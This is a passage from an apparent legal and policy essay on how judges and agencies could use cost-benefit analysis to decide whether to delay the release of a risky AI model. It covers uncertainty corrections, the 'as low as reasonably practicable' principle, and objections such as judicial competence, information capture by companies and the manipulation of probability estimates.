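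The staff still have to record the chance that their analysis is wrong, and this correction could easily determine the decision. Even if the tests bring the estimate down to 0.6 in 10,000, a 5 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 100 raises the total to about 5.6 in 10,000, and the delay looks justified again. Almost all of that total comes from a danger nobody has described, so nobody can say whether the delay would reduce it. The agency should count such a correction only if someone identifies a specific weakness in the analysis, such as a type of control system that the replica left out.

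Two other factors could change the result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends the British safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". British regulators generally take this to mean that a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disportionate to its benefit. If the agency accepted costs of up to three times the benefit, the delay would have to remove only about 8 percent of the original risk. If the company instead proved that earlier release would save 100 lives a month through better medical care, the delay would lead to another 300 deaths, valued at $4.26 billion, and would have to remove about 73 percent of the risk.

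If the agency decides against the delay, it should say that reducing the risk is not worth the cost, not that the risk is negligible. Kent makes this distinction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, arguing that a cost-benefit analysis can never show that a risk is negligible.

### Objections to the procedure

Judges may not be competent to do any of this. According to Jurs, the legal scholar Harold Korn wrote in 1966 that the judicial system had an "extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results" on technical questions. Johnson's method, which is to examine the experts rather than the science, answers only part of this objection, because a judge also has to decide whether a test supports a link. The procedure makes this easier by giving the judge narrow questions that a neutral expert can help answer. Judges will still make mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer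 temporary orders and to leave the hardest cases to agencies with technical staff.

Companies and activists could both manipulate the procedure. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of a decision by supplying large amounts of complex information. A company could also leave a dangerous link untested so that it stayed conjectural, or keep asking for more evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that the article on evidence-based policy did not disclose. These ties do not make the article wrong, but a court should require every expert to disclose theirs.

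A defendant can also make a route look improbable by dividing it into more links. If a link has a 50 percent chance, and the defendant splits it into five and gives each 50 percent, its combined probability falls to about 3 percent. The decision-maker can prevent this by asking for the probability of each link given the ones before it. Activists have the opposite incentive, and may propose a new route whenever someone disproves the old one. A judge should make them choose their routes before the hearing and support each one with evidence.

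The numbers may also seem more precise than they are. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe as the upper end of its range, and also uses 25, 10 and 5 percent. The value assigned to a life is also a policy choice. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued children's lives at twice those of adults, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Johnson points out that American tort law awards nothing for death itself.

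Choosing between two safeguards often doesn't require an exact probability. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, changing the assumptions affects the level of risk more than the comparison between policies. Deciding whether to impose a $2 billion delay is different, because the delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above a break-even point. But the agency in the invented case only has to decide which side of that point the risk is on. If it cannot tell, it should say so and order the test.

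Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, and a statute with a clear threshold would be better than a judge's guess. But legislatures may not act in time. Phillips-Robins notes that voters rarely reward politicians for spending money today to prevent a disaster decades away. Until legislators act, a judge can limit any order to one model and a short period, so that they can replace it with their own rule before it expires.
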